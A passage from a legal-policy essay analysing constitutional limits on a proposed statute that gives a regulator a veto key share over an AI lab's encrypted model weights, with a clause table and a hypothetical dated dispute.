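A regulator's refusal to supply its key share might be a seizure. Courts define a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it, and a lab that cannot decrypt its own weights could argue that the refusal meets this definition. The government would answer that the lab still has the file and accepted the shared-key arrangement as a condition of its licence. Even if the lab won that point, the seizure would be lawful if it was reasonable, which again depends on the grounds for the refusal and how long it lasts.

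Inspections that accompany a key share also raise a Fourth Amendment problem. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court has exempted a few heavily regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, from the warrant requirement. AI development is too new for a statute to safely rely on that exception, so the statute would need to let a lab challenge an inspection or a demand for records before complying.

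### What hearing a refused lab is owed

The government must use fair procedures before it deprives anyone of property. If the statute said only that the regulator "may" consent, officials could argue that a lab had no right to their consent and so lost nothing when they refused. The lab would reply that the weights were already its property. Congress could settle the matter by requiring the regulator to consent unless it finds one of the grounds for refusal listed in the statute.

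Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what procedure is fair by weighing how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and whether more procedure would prevent it, and how much that procedure would burden the government. A lab could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, and officials could easily misjudge a technical question. But leaked weights cannot be recovered, so a court would probably let the regulator refuse to use its key share first and hold a hearing soon afterwards.

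How soon a decision must come is less certain. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a suspended bank president could wait up to 90 days for a decision. For a lab, a wait that long could use up most of a new model's lead over its rivals.

Officials would often say that their evidence was secret. President Obama cited national security when he ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy training site in Oregon. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had a right to notice, to the unclassified evidence behind the decision and to a chance to answer it. A lab refused a key share could expect about the same, but it would have no right to see classified evidence.

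### The clauses

The table gives the clauses that the statute would need, with figures chosen for illustration.

| Clause | What it could say | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Unpublished models above a set amount of training computation, released or not | Licensing of universities and small firms; a secret model that escapes the law |
| Holder | One named civilian agency, with a sealed copy of its share at a federal court | A president moving the share to a more obedient office |
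| Power | Veto only; no other law can force the lab to contribute its own share | Officials running the model without the lab |
| Operations | Loading on new machines, moving the key and changing the holders, but not routine restarts | Officials vetoing daily work; a lab reissuing the shares without the regulator |
| Grounds | A short, closed list that excludes the model's opinions and the lab's politics | Punishment, favouritism and bargaining |
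| Deadline | Ten days, after which the lab can ask the court to open its copy | Refusal by silence |
| Reasons | A signed statement with the unclassified evidence | Bias that nobody can detect |
| Court review | A hearing within a week and a ruling within two | A victory that comes too late to matter |
| Reports | Quarterly figures on requests, delays, refusals and conditions, sent to both parties in Congress | Hidden abuse, and approvals given too easily |
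| Penalties | Prison for misusing the share or keeping a secret readable copy; damages for a wronged lab | Misuse that costs the culprit nothing |
| End date | The law lapses after five years unless Congress renews it, and the court then gives the lab its copy | An emergency power that becomes permanent; a model that nobody can unlock |

The Constitution probably requires some version of the clauses on grounds, deadlines, reasons and court review. Congress would have to add the other clauses itself, because a court would not.

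The clause defining which models the statute covers should be narrow. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he could accept government vetting if it covered only the leading labs' biggest models and followed formal procedures that were hard to abuse. Excluding published weights would not weaken security, since a key share cannot protect them. It would also match existing export rules, which exempt widely available software. The Harvard Law Review traces that exemption to First Amendment values.

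The grounds for refusal could include machines that fail inspection, software that would let someone copy readable weights, and a request that the lab's board has not approved. Officials would have to publish the standards for each. When the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* objected that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for doing so. A closed list of grounds answers both objections, but it would omit dangers that Congress did not foresee. The statute could allow an emergency refusal on other grounds for seven days, or longer if a judge agrees.

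Involving a court is safer than treating the agency's silence as consent, because a judge can check whether the agency failed to answer or the lab blocked its refusal. The court would hold only a sealed copy of the agency's share, so the government still could not decrypt anything without the lab.

Prison would deter officials more than it would deter a president. *Trump v. United States* (2024) gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates who break federal law for him. A pardon would not cancel a lab's claim for damages, which the Treasury would pay. The reports could also list every contact between the White House and the agency about a particular request. Banning these contacts would be constitutionally riskier, because the President is entitled to supervise officials he can dismiss.

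A court could also strike down the statute's limits on a key holder but leave the holder's power in place. In 2020, the Supreme Court struck down the job protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's director but kept the agency, leaving its powers with a director the President could dismiss. A court might similarly strike down a waiting period for new key holders, giving the President immediate use of the share. Congress could prevent this by providing that if a court strikes down any limit on the holder, the lab receives the court's copy of the share and the holder's veto ends.

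### One request, with dates

Suppose the law is in force in 2028, and a lab that runs its newest model in Virginia wants to move a second copy to a new data centre in Ohio. The agency refuses, and the lab challenges it:

1. **Monday 6 March.** The lab files its request with the agency and the court clerk on the same day, so nobody can dispute when the clock started. It lists the model's fingerprint, the 400 machines, their software, who will have access and the 90 days it wants.
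2. **Thursday 16 March.** On its last permitted day, the agency refuses. Its signed statement says that six machines run software that does not match the approved version and could expose readable weights. It attaches the machines' records.
3. **Monday 20 March.** The lab asks the court to overrule the agency, arguing that the mismatch is a harmless update.
4. **Monday 27 March.** At the hearing, the agency has to show that the software could expose the weights.
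5. **Monday 3 April.** On the last day for a ruling, the judge finds that the update is harmless.
6. **Tuesday 4 April.** The agency contributes its share. If it disobeyed, the court would open its own copy that day. The model loads in Ohio 29 days after the request, with permission until 3 July.

The lab had a quicker option. If it had replaced the software on the six machines and applied again on 20 March, the agency would have had to answer by 30 March.

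If the agency instead never replied, the lab could go to court on Friday 17 March, and the judge might give the agency until Tuesday 21 March to explain itself. If the agency had no good explanation, the court would open its copy after a total delay of 15 days and allow 30 days of use, so that the agency could examine the site properly before the lab applied to renew.

Suppose the President had told the agency to hold up the request until the lab stopped criticising him. Officials could stay silent and lose in 15 days, or invent a ground and have to prove it to a judge. In either case the lab would keep earning money from the Virginia copy. A new model would have no other copy, so at $20 million a day the full 29 days would cost the lab $580 million. Congress might therefore halve the deadlines for a model's first loading.

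The same clauses are less effective against a dishonest lab. If the chief executive wanted the Ohio machines for a private project, he could file perfect paperwork, and officials who suspected him but had no proof would lose. Congress could require the lab to prove the facts that only it knows, such as who will use the machines and for what. A court that regarded the transfer as speech might object, since *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. The requirement would probably survive for a transfer between a lab's own buildings, where the speech claim is weakest.
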